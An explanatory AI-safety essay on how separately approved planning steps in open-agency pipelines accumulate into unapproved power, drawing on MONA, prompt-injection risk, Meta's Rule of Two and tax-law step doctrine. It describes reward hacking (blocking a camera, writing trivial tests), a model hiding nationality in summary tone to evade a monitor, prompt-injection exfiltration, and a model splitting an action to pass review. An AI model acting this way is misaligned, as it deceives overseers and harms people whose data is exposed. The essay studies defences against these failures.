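# Preparatory actions whose purpose becomes visible only in later planning cycles

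## How steps approved one at a time add up to something nobody approved

Some AI systems handle large tasks in rounds. In each round, the system drafts a plan, reviewers check it, a person approves it and software carries it out. The next round starts where the last one stopped. Reviewers usually judge the current plan. A plan can pass review without any deception and still leave behind something (an account, a copy of some data, a standing permission) that is mainly used much later, for another purpose. As these leftovers accumulate, they may give the system a power that no reviewer would have granted all at once.

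Banks, planning authorities and rival states have dealt with versions of this problem for far longer than AI developers have. In AI, the problem is clearest in a design called open agency, because its safety depends heavily on the review of plans.

### The open-agency pipeline

Open agency is a design in which separate components propose plans, evaluate them and carry them out, and humans choose among them. The Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, put it forward as an alternative to the single opaque agent that both plans and acts. One planning cycle, meaning one round of proposing, reviewing, approving and executing a plan, runs like this:

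1. People state a goal as a prompt, and several generative models return different plans.
2. Other models, independent of the proposers, compare and criticise the plans. The system discards most of them.
3. Humans choose one of those that remain.
4. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under a schedule and a budget.
5. Monitors check the results, and what they find guides the revision of the plan and the next round of proposals.

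Drexler had in mind jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time and therefore many planning cycles. The design describes roles and how they relate, and one very capable model could in principle fill them all. An opaque agent with open-ended goals might secretly plan to gain power, so Drexler proposes tasks with limited time and money, and plans that are open to inspection. In his account, no component needs a lasting goal of its own.

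But a deadline and a budget apply to one task, and the things the task produced can outlast both.

### What one cycle leaves for the next

Carried-over state is whatever one planning cycle leaves for the next, such as files, accounts, permissions, money or commitments. A preparatory action is an approved step whose main use comes in a later cycle. Most preparatory actions are innocent, as when a builder pours foundations months before anyone can use the building. A pipeline that blocked every such step could never build a factory.

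Carried-over state undermines a convenient argument that a system is safe. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that keep state between tasks, sets out the argument. If an agent resets after every task, a designer only has to consider one episode at a time, and the agent behaves well when the prompt is clean and it has authority for each tool it uses. That reasoning fails once retained state can authorize later actions. A stored credential can open a system long after the user meant the access to end, even if nothing in the current prompt looks odd.

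Ding and colleagues limit their claim to agent state that is both retained and consequential. They consider the objection that researchers may neglect this area because most agent state is disposable and a stale plan or a wrong preference is easy to overwrite, and they concede it for short-lived state. Of the 435 works they classified, only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 offered a way to roll state back. Those figures describe the research literature and do not measure how often deployed systems go wrong.

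A retained credential needs more care than a remembered fact, which can mislead an agent but doesn't give it the power to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, therefore distinguishes persistent memory from persistent authority and calls for renewal conditions, revocation and budget limits on any agent that can repeatedly change live systems. The review also finds much stronger public evidence on agents that finish a bounded episode than on agents that manage obligations over weeks or months, the time scale on which preparatory actions matter.

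According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, stops before certain commands and asks the user for approval. If the user picks "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command, the program normally writes a rule to a settings file and applies it in all future sessions on the same code repository. Approval to edit files, by contrast, lapses when the session ends. Claude Code offers the lasting option only where the prompt can show the user everything that option would allow.

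When the agent later strings several commands together on one line, the line generally runs without a prompt if each command has been cleared individually. Anthropic has made some exceptions for combinations it knows can be dangerous. For example, moving to a different folder and running the version-control program git there triggers a prompt even when each half only reads data, because git can execute scripts it finds in the new folder. Dangerous combinations that nobody has thought of would have no such rule.

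It can even be hard to tell where one planning cycle ends and the next begins. *Position* (2025), which argues for regulating advanced agents by the sequences of actions they carry out, points out that it is unclear what counts as a single run of a model when the system may store the results and reuse them later.

### An example in four cycles

A hypothetical mail-order company uses an open-agency pipeline to cut complaints about late parcels. Every step in this example is ordinary.

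| Cycle | Approved step | Ordinary use | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An account with an outside cloud provider | Hosts a page of delivery statistics | The account and its credentials |
| 2 | A copy of the customer database in that account | Analysts run queries without slowing the live shop | Names, addresses and orders of every customer |
| 3 | A nightly job in which a language model reads new complaints, looks up the orders and writes a summary | Staff start the day with a digest | A process that runs unattended and can read the copy |
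| 4 | Permission for the account to send files to outside addresses | The parcel carrier gets a weekly list of late deliveries | A way out for any file in the account |

A reviewer could defend each of these approvals. But by the end of cycle 4, they have together given an unattended process, running on an account outside the company's main systems, access to the whole customer database and the ability to send files anywhere. Nobody would approve that as a single request. The permission granted in cycle 4 applies to the whole account, not just the weekly list, so the nightly job from cycle 3 gets it too. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the plan for cycle 4 need not mention the nightly job.

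This can end badly even if every component works as intended. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider controls, and a means of communicating externally. Language models tend to follow instructions wherever they find them, so an attacker could write a customer complaint that tells the model to send the database to a certain address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Willison lists many such vulnerabilities in commercial products and says that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly. He worries about users who combine tools themselves, because then no vendor can fix the combination. The mail-order company is in the same position, having combined its tools over four separate approvals.

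Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit based on a similar list. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or data, and it changes things or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The plan for the nightly job involves outside text and private data, and the plan for the weekly list involves private data and outside communication, so each plan has only two of the properties. The rule therefore protects the company only if someone applies it to the nightly job as it stands after cycle 4, when the job has all three.

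Meta also restarts its count with each session. If one session reads the complaints and writes a file, and a later session sends the file out, each can stay within the limit. The count is therefore reliable only if reviewers treat anything left over from earlier sessions as input to the present one, and as suspect as a stranger's email. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes the same pattern in fleets of agents, where one agent reads from a sensitive source and a later one writes related values into a different application. The result breaks policy even if neither agent is malicious. The paper proposes judging a pending action by its target, its contents and the history of the session.

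### Three kinds of build-up

Whether looking at the history helps depends on how the steps combine. A reviewer can judge a plan by its contents alone (per-cycle review) or together with earlier plans and what they left behind (combined review). Either way, the reviewer measures a change against a baseline, the state of affairs used as the starting point.

The mail-order case is an example of **complementary build-up**. Suppose the full set of four pieces, A, B, C and D, is worth 10 to someone who wants to misuse it, and any smaller set is worth 0. Let V be the value of a set. A reviewer who sees only the fourth plan computes V(D) − V(nothing) = 0 and has no reason to object, but a reviewer with the inventory computes V(A, B, C, D) − V(A, B, C) = 10 and stops the plan.

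The first three steps score 0 under both methods, so combined review flags nothing until the fourth. Whichever piece comes last receives the full score of 10, and it may well be the most ordinary of the four. Refusing it works, but the other three pieces stay in place and the system needs only one more approval to complete the set. The reviewer must also know which sets are dangerous. With twenty items already in the inventory, a new item could form a set of four with any of 1,140 different triples.

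*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, isolates this kind of harm on a smaller scale. In each task, the user's instruction and every page the agent sees are harmless on their own. To recognize the danger, the agent must connect a fact about a person, a fact about an object and a rule that links them, all on different pages, before it confirms a step that it cannot undo. Every task has a harmless twin with one fact about the object changed, so that an agent cannot get a perfect score by refusing every final confirmation. A reviewer of plans could cheat in the same way, by rejecting anything that touches a large inventory. *SEAM* tests only single tasks of ten to twelve steps, but an agent that missed the connection there would hardly do better if the facts were spread over several months of approvals.

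In **additive build-up**, the steps are alike and their effects sum. Suppose that each of ten successive plans lets the nightly job read one more of the company's record systems, which adds 1 unit of exposure. The company forbids any step that adds more than 3 units, and would not knowingly accept a total above 8. All ten plans pass the per-step limit, but the total is too high from the ninth plan onwards.

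A reviewer can see the inventory and its full history and still approve every step. If she asks how much each plan adds to what is already there, the answer is always 1, so she never objects. Her measurements are correct, but she takes them from the wrong baseline, one that moves up with each approval. If she measured from the start, she would see that the ninth step brings the exposure to 9, and she would refuse it.

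Haraldsson's *The Tyranny of small steps archetype (agent based)* describes a related pattern using system dynamics, the study of how stocks and feedbacks change over time. Activities that may be unrelated are each too small for the system's surveillance to detect, but together they reduce its tolerance. Haraldsson attributes this to poor visibility between the local level, where the steps happen, and the level that oversees the whole. The example with ten plans is worse in one respect, because the reviewer can see every step.

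Permissions can expand gradually in the same way. Ding and colleagues describe a shopping assistant whose user likes a quick checkout. Over many turns, the stored preference becomes permission to skip confirming a purchase, although no single turn looks harmful.

**Binding build-up.** Earlier steps can also make later ones more harmful to refuse. Suppose the pipeline first proposes giving the parcel carrier live access to the whole customer database. The convenience is worth 1 and the harm is 4, so the reviewer refuses. Two smaller steps go ahead instead: a weekly data feed to the carrier, and later a promise to customers that the carrier will answer parcel queries instantly. Each brings a gain of 1 but also creates a dependence, and unwinding it will do a harm of 2 if live access never comes.

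When live access comes up again, refusing it would lose the gain of 1 and another 4 from broken arrangements. That total of 5 exceeds the harm of 4 from granting access, so the reviewer approves. Her arithmetic is correct, since approval leaves the company at 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1 and refusal would leave it at 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, but the company would be at 0 if it had never begun.

Full information at the last step does not help this reviewer, because by then approval is the better choice. To avoid a loss, the reviewer would have had to refuse the weekly feed, when the plan for that step showed only a gain. Commitments to outsiders are especially prone to this problem. Ding and colleagues class messages, payments and the like as consequences that an agent no longer fully owns once it has committed them, so deleting a file or revoking a permission does not undo them.

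Real cases mix these kinds. The four approvals at the mail-order company form a complementary set, but if the carrier has planned its routes around the weekly list, withdrawing the permission from cycle 4 also has drawbacks.

### Planned and unplanned

The same four approvals can come about in two ways. In a staged sequence, someone or something deliberately splits up the steps so that no single approval shows the aim. In an unintended build-up, the steps produce the same result without anyone planning it, as when four teams at the company each have an ordinary need and the pipeline serves them in turn.

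Structuring is a staged sequence in which someone splits cash transactions so that each stays below the amount that triggers a report. AI systems can also deliberately split an action into steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one of the company's models did this in a case where each step could look acceptable but the outcome would not have been approved.

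The ecologist William Odum (1982) described the unplanned form in *Tyranny of small decisions*, a phrase he borrowed from the economist Alfred Kahn. Small, apparently independent decisions add up to what is in effect a big decision, and the people at higher levels never address the central question directly. In one of Odum's examples, almost half of the coastal marshland of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared tract by tract between 1950 and 1970, though nobody had decided on a loss of that size.

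After cycle 4, the inventory and the danger from the forged complaint are the same in both cases, but the evidence a reviewer might find differs. A staged sequence may leave traces of its purpose, such as a plan that takes a roundabout route to its stated aim or a request that stops just short of a limit. An unintended build-up has no hidden purpose, so a reviewer looking for bad intent will clear it every time. But nobody in an unintended build-up is trying to get round the safeguards, so a fixed limit that a deliberate planner would learn to evade may work quite well.

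There are four competing proposals for preventing separately approved steps from adding up to something nobody approved. The first is to judge each plan on its own, with enough foresight to see where it leads. The second is to judge linked steps as one project. The third is to limit totals and let permissions expire, regardless of the steps' purpose, which works better for ten similar increments than for four dissimilar pieces. The fourth is to hold a fixed line and resist every small advance across it, as states try to do against rivals who take territory a little at a time. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether anyone can recognise a preparatory step before it is used, how much it helps reviewers to see earlier sessions, and what people do once they know where a threshold lies. They also disagree about whether a dangerous build-up requires a planner who intends it, and how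 to judge an earlier approval fairly once the outcome is known.

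## The case for judging each plan on its own, with foresight

A preparatory action takes effort now and brings a benefit in a later planning cycle. A planner that never gets credit for the later benefit has no reason to act for the sake of that benefit. The first of the four proposals therefore has reviewers judge each plan when it comes up, looking as far ahead as they can, and gives the planner credit based only on their judgement. At the mail-order company, the page of delivery statistics would have to justify the plan for a cloud account. Anything the account made possible in cycle 4 would count only if the reviewers foresaw it and wanted it.

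Judging each plan on its own, with foresight, is meant to discourage hidden purposes as well as catch bad plans. Reviewers may be poor at spotting hidden purposes, but fewer plans should have them if hidden purposes are never rewarded.

### Obstacles to a staged sequence

Several features of the design in Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) would hinder anyone who tried to use it to carry out a staged sequence of actions, though the work is not specifically about preparatory actions.

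The plans are written in a form that other components can act on and that people may also be able to read. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. Rejecting such plans would stop a request for a cloud account with no stated use, but not the four plans at the mail-order company, each of which had a good and true explanation.

The plans must also pass review by critics who gain nothing from the scheme. Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), lists conditions that make collusion between AI systems fragile. These are many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, narrow communication channels between them, and the ability of a single defector to make the collusion fail. Suppose each of five critics has a 30% chance of noticing what a plan is really for. If their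 errors are independent, at least one of them notices 83% of the time. If all five share the same blind spot, the chance stays at 30%. Drexler also lists similarity between systems as a condition that helps collusion, so a developer who uses one model for every role needs another source of independence, such as different training or information.

Carrying out a project in small increments gives monitors many chances to stop it before it does much harm. This helps less against gradual build-up, since a small increment is also easier to approve without close scrutiny.

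The planner's lack of memory matters most here. Drexler expects developers to apply fixed models to a series of problems, which in effect produces "history-blind, single-move decisions". A planner that remembers nothing of cycle 1 by cycle 4 can't rely on finishing what it started. It would have to leave a message in the carried-over state or rely on a later copy to have the same idea unprompted. The second is more plausible than it sounds, because a fixed model has the same tendencies every time it runs. If it tends to request slightly more access than it needs, it will do so in every cycle, even though it remembers nothing.

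If reviewers also can't see the history of earlier planning cycles, they can't tell what the fourth permission at the mail-order company completes. The proposal therefore works best when the history is hidden from planners but available to reviewers. How much the history helps reviewers is a separate empirical question.

### Approval in place of results

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) offers a rule for how a planner should choose. It describes an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent takes whatever action it judges will lead to the best result, even one the overseer could never have predicted, whereas an approval-directed agent acts only when the action looks good both to itself and to the overseer. In chess, it would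 play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

Christiano concedes that the weaker of the agent and its overseer limits the quality of each decision. But the overseer doesn't have to rate every action in person. The agent predicts how the overseer would rate an action if the overseer had hours to think, many assistants and powerful computers. It can do this for very small decisions, billions of them if necessary. In a chess program, the overseer might rate how the program searches for moves and leave the choice of move to the search.

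Christiano also expects such an agent to fail gently. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a motive to conceal the problem.

In one of his examples, an agent is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is truly best and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. To prevent this, the overseer has to rate actions by what could be known beforehand, or penalize crossing an unsafe bridge very heavily. Preparatory actions pose a similar problem because nearly all of them are harmless, so an evaluator who only asks whether a plan is probably fine will approve the rare harmful one.

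Christiano states the assumption needed to get from good actions to good behaviour overall: if the overseer is coherent, a series of steps she rates highly adds up to behaviour she would approve of. The reviewer who granted access to ten record systems one at a time, but would have refused access to all ten together, was not coherent in this sense. Foresight of this kind requires an overseer who measures from the right baseline, and approval-direction alone can't provide such an overseer.

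### What MONA changes in training

The idea stayed largely conceptual until Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned it into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA modifies reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers let a model act, score the results and adjust the model towards whatever scored well. A model trained with RL may score well in ways its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

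Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In the single-step kind, one undesired action earns a high reward. In the multi-step kind, the high return requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The second definition describes a complementary build-up that benefits the agent.

Ordinary RL encourages such sequences because it passes credit backwards. In simplified form, the two objectives for an action taken now are:

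- **Ordinary RL:** maximise r(now) + γ × r(next step) + γ² × r(the step after) + … up to the end of the episode.
- **MONA:** maximise rI(now) + rA(now).

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. In the second line, rI is the immediate reward and rA is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can consider effects as far ahead as she likes, but she has to form her estimate without observing what the action leads to, and rewards from later steps never count toward the earlier one. A MONA agent can still follow a long plan, as long as the overseer can see why each step makes sense.

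The paper supports this with a theorem about incentives, based on a diagram in which arrows run from the agent's action to everything it affects, and on to every reward that its objective counts. The agent has an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a path from the action to one of those rewards. In ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state and reward, whereas in MONA they end at the current step. They still run through the approval, so the agent has an incentive to make a human rater believe that its action will turn out well. MONA therefore does not prevent single-step hacking. Farquhar and colleagues consider that the easier problem, since the overseer has only one action to understand.

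In an open agency, the natural step would be one planning cycle. The developers would base the planner's reward on what evaluators think of a plan when they read it, and would not adjust the reward after seeing how the plan turned out.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, the simplest of the paper's experiments, contains an almost pure preparatory action. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. The designers want it to deliver one box. A camera pointed along the bottom row towards the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can deliver both.

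Parking the box in front of the camera earns nothing by itself, but it can lead to a larger reward later. Suppose that after pushing the box towards the hole, the agent needs four more moves to finish honestly and score 1, while after parking it, the agent needs ten more moves to score 2. Each move loses 0.01. (The numbers of moves are invented, but the points are those of the experiment.) Without discounting, ordinary RL values the honest push at −0.01 + 1 − 0.04 = 0.95 and the parking at −0.01 + 2 − 0.10 = 1.89, so the agent learns to park.

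The experimenters based the approval on how well an agent that delivers only one box could do from each position. If parking the box puts the honest finish at least eight moves away, parking gets an approval of at most 0.92 and a total of at most 0.91, while the honest push still gets 0.95. The MONA agent therefore doesn't park the box, and it didn't need to be told that cameras matter.

In the experiment, agents that optimised only one step ahead did not block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. With the noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even when there was a lot of it, some horizon still let the agent perform well without blocking the camera. They also made the camera harder to block by using semi-transparent boxes, so the agent needed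 up to three. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could safely optimise. Developers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest trick takes and would have to guess cautiously.

Another test started from a neural network that always cheated. MONA training removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach the honest behaviour from scratch. The network had already learned to cheat and stopped when cheating was no longer rewarded, so MONA does not work merely by keeping an agent from discovering how to cheat.

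If a MONA agent finds the camera already blocked, one box delivered and the second box one push from the hole, it will take the extra point. The push earns an immediate reward of 1, and no approval in this set-up is large enough to outweigh that. MONA removes the agent's reason to prepare this situation, but it doesn't protect against the same situation when someone else prepared it or it came about by accident, and carried-over state can produce either.

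*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returns to this environment and reports the exact rates from DeepMind's released data on the neural-network version. Ordinary RL ended with 91.5% cheating and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% cheating and 99.9% intended behaviour. These rates confirm what the published data contain, but they don't come from a new run of the full experiment.

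Heath's own contribution was to replace the perfect approval with a learned one, as any real overseer would have to. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the difference between the two estimates served as the approval. The best run showed no cheating, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that mostly fails at the task has hardly any opportunity to cheat. The runs were also very short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most were not repeated. Longer training could bring back the ability to do the task, the cheating or both.

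### Tests, loans and an auction

Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model that newer ones have long since overtaken. Each episode had just two steps.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rated each test from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness but ignored whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The experimenters trained the model on 649 problems, evaluated it on 500, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve visibly. They suspect this instruction affected the training in subtle ways.

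Writing easy tests is the preparatory action. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary RL had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA model received the same scores for each step of the task, but the program's success did not count towards the reward for writing the tests. Its measured reward was lower, but it did better on high-quality held-out tests.

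In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The experimenters built the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and cash flow predicted that answer in 70% of cases. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary.

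The model trained with ordinary RL scored above that ceiling, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model had learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an English teacher with the same figures as having "very little disposable income" that called for careful consideration. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary RL model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score, which had stayed at about the ceiling, did not change.

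The monitor had little effect on these results. In one run the experimenters accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model trained with ordinary RL still hid them. The experimenters think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

One experiment showed no difference between ordinary RL and MONA, because ordinary RL never settled into multi-step hacking that MONA could prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the experimenters expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some hid their price limits in the size of their opening bids, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The experimenters blame the complicated learning set-up.

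All these environments are small, and the experimenters built each of the successful ones around a trick they already knew. The results show that the mechanism works where a multi-step trick exists and a sensible approval signal is available. Estimating how often real planning systems would prepare for later cycles without intervention requires other evidence.

### When results leak back in

MONA requires approval that does not depend on later outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as approval for the summary. The hacking returned, even though the agent had no future self to coordinate with. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model towards the profitable answer.

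The paper orders six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself after this action | Excludes plans she couldn't complete |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Excludes plans whose use she can't see |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without saying that it comes from a hack |
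| She finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary RL, except for whatever the simulator leaves out |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Identical to ordinary RL |

Results can also affect selection when a developer chooses between whole pipelines. Suppose the mail-order company runs ten versions of its planning model for a year and keeps the one with the fewest complaints about late parcels. Every version was trained only on forward-looking approval. But if one version habitually asks for accounts and data early on, and is kept because this reduced complaints by December, the company has selected for that habit. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this kind of selection, but it amounts to the last row of the table on a slower schedule. Christiano had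 a related worry about searches that treat agents as black boxes and keep those that score well, because such searches give the designer very crude control over what the selected agent pursues.

A supporter of per-cycle review can reply that the company should choose between versions by having raters judge their old plans without seeing the results. This would keep results from influencing the choice, but few companies would want to ignore a year of evidence about which planner works. A milder rule would let results inform the next plan but not the planner's reward. Open agency already needs results to inform later plans, because its monitors feed them into plan revisions. Keeping results out of the reward is harder, because a developer would want to train the next model on records of which plans succeeded.

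### How far the overseer has to see

MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead of the agent's. If the overseer can't see why a step is useful, the agent won't learn to take it. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They doubt that MONA could have found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also accepts that myopic training reduces performance, and adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

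Farquhar and colleagues prove limits on this loss in performance. A MONA agent behaves optimally if the approval is ideal, and does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do from each position. The agent can therefore outperform the people it learns from, though normally not by as much as one trained with ordinary RL. They considered this loss too great for the systems of early 2025, for which they recommended better monitoring instead. They proposed MONA for systems whose reward hacking humans can no longer detect.

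For preparatory actions, the more serious difficulty is a step that deserves approval on its own merits but also happens to set up something bad. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a short-sighted agent can complete the first half of a hack by accident if that half earns a high reward anyway. They expect this to be rare, because harmful tricks that look good are hard to find without searching for them. That is reasonable for tricks that need an unlikely series of moves, but less reassuring for accounts, permissions and copies of data, which ordinary work produces all the time. All four plans at the mail-order company would have earned honest approval, and MONA would have trained the planner to keep proposing plans like them. Removing the incentive works against staged sequences but does very little about an unintended build-up, where only the overseer's knowledge of the combination can help.

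Step size also matters, because MONA no longer applies if a single plan is large enough to contain both the preparation and the payoff. In the programming experiment, for instance, the model could have written a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. But smaller steps require more approvals, and at each one the overseer sees less of where the series is going.

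### One strong component, or many ordinary ones

Nate Soares made a more basic objection in 2022, before Drexler published *The Open Agency Model*. He was replying to an imagined Drexler who defended the earlier proposal to divide AI into separate services, and he warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. Soares expects that either the services will lack the heart of intelligence and be unable to do anything that matters, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem, "hard parts and all". In the second case, dividing AI into services would only move the problem.

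Drexler answers that the design doesn't depend on weak components. Giving each system only part of the work doesn't mean making it less capable, and in his argument about collusion he assumes that individual systems might be superintelligent and untrustworthy. A highly capable planner with bad intentions would still need the critics to approve its plans and other agents to carry them out.

This answers part of the objection. A planner that needs its critics to conspire with it is in a weak position if they are numerous, varied and unable to talk to it freely. But preparatory work can get past honest critics without any collusion if they can't see four cycles ahead, which may be the case when the planner is much more capable than they are. Soares is right here that the difficulty returns inside one component, and the proposal is only as strong as its weakest evaluators or the tools that help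 them.

Some readers of Drexler's post worried about the opposite case, in which the system as a whole is dangerous though none of its components is. Drexler argues that goals are easy to change in an open agency because they arrive as prompts. His critics answered that systems of many parts can strongly resist changes to their goals. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all do this, even though no single ant intends to. The comparison is fair to use against Drexler because he himself presents open agencies as following the pattern of human organisations. Christiano similarly noted that an agent composed of parts that each seek the overseer's approval may, as a whole, make decisions too subtle for the overseer to understand. He considered this an advantage because it lets the whole become cleverer than its overseer.

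Drexler replies that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, so the ability to correct course is part of the design. This is convincing for an organisation that has just started, but after several cycles, any revision has to start from what the earlier plans left behind. In a binding build-up like the one with the parcel carrier, a new prompt changes the goal in a second. But evaluators who honestly judge each plan by its consequences will still reject every plan to withdraw the carrier's access, so the old goal persists even though no component is defending it.

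## The case for judging linked steps as one

The parcel carrier's access to the customer database became hard to withdraw because reviewers had judged the weekly feed, the promise to customers and the live access separately. If they had judged them together at the start, they would have weighed a gain of 3 against a harm of 4 and refused. The second proposal is therefore to review the whole sequence together, much as OpenAI monitors its agents' action sequences and not just single actions.

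Judging linked steps as one would help, but it is hard to decide which steps belong together. The reviewer of the weekly feed would have had to know that two more requests were coming. Linking too few plans would return her to per-cycle review, while linking every related plan would mean investigating the whole company whenever someone requested a new folder. Courts and regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and their rules lead to quite different answers when applied to a pipeline.

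### Three tests from tax law

Under the step-transaction doctrine, US courts sometimes treat a series of steps as a single transaction for tax purposes. The US Tax Court, quoted in The Tax Adviser, described a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only because the direct route would have different tax consequences. A court can disregard those stops. But many series of steps are not detours, and courts have used three tests to decide when to treat steps as one.

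Under the binding-commitment test, a court treats an early step and later ones as one transaction only if the parties were already committed to the later steps when they took the early one. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone moved its business in three states into a new company, Northwest, and offered Northwest's shares to its own shareholders for less than they were worth. The shareholders would owe no tax on the discount if, among other conditions, Pacific parted with at least 80% of the shares. It sold about 57% in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The Gordons had paid $4,096 for 256 shares that were trading at about $26 each, for a gain of about $2,560, and they wanted the court to count the two sales together.

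The Court refused. In 1961 Pacific had told its shareholders only that it expected to sell the rest within about three years, without promising any amount, date or price. The justices would not leave the tax treatment of the first sale "unfixed" while waiting for events that might never happen.

This test lets everyone know on the day of the first step whether the steps will be judged as one, but people can escape it by not signing anything. According to the California Tax Lawyer (2002), most courts have considered such a requirement far too rigid.

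The mutual-interdependence test is whether one step would have been fruitless without the others. A standard citation is *American Bantam Car Company v. Commissioner* (1948). Investors had transferred the assets of a car maker to a new company in return for its common stock, and later passed some of that stock to underwriters who had sold other shares to the public. The U.S. Tax Court treated the two steps as separate, partly because the first made sense whether or not the second followed. The court used the same test to decide part of *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, in which landowners had given a conservation group separate options to buy three parcels at a low price. The court rejected the tax authority's attempt to treat the three transfers as one, because the group could exercise any of the options without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

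Under the end-result test, a court treats the steps as one if the parties intended them from the outset to lead to one particular result. In *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969), the juice company Minute Maid bought the shares of Tenco, a coffee producer, for cash, promissory notes and its own stock, and then merged Tenco into itself. The court treated the purchase and the merger as one transaction, even though Minute Maid had no binding commitment to merge when it bought the shares. A summary in Tax Notes gives interdependence and the end result as the basic criteria, and explains that *Gordon* concerned a different type of reorganisation.

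In both *Gordon* and *King Enterprises*, the taxpayer wanted the steps judged as one. An honest planner may want the same thing, because a request to pour foundations looks wasteful until the reviewer sees the plan for the factory they will support.

### The tests applied to the mail-order company

The interdependence test is useful only if it checks whether the earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones. Checking the reverse reveals little, because later steps nearly always depend on earlier ones. The nightly job at the mail-order company needed the account, but it also needed the company's electricity contract.

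On that reading, the answers depend on how the four approvals came about:

| What happened | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams each had an ordinary need | Links nothing | Links nothing | Links nothing |
| A planner wanted to get the database out from the start, and found a real use for every step | Links nothing | Links nothing | Links all four |
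| The same planner left the account, the copy and the job idle until cycle 4 | Links nothing | Links all four | Links all four |
| In cycle 1, the company signed a contract to send the carrier a weekly list drawn from a copy of the data in this account | Links 1, 2 and 4 | Links nothing | Links 1, 2 and 4 |

The first row is the most worrying because it carries the same danger as the second, but no test joins its steps. Even in the last row, where a signed contract makes the link obvious, the tests leave out the nightly job from cycle 3, the step that exposes the data to text written by outsiders.

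The end-result test works best against a staged sequence, if someone can prove the aim. In an open agency, no component needs a lasting goal, so it may be unclear whose aim counts.

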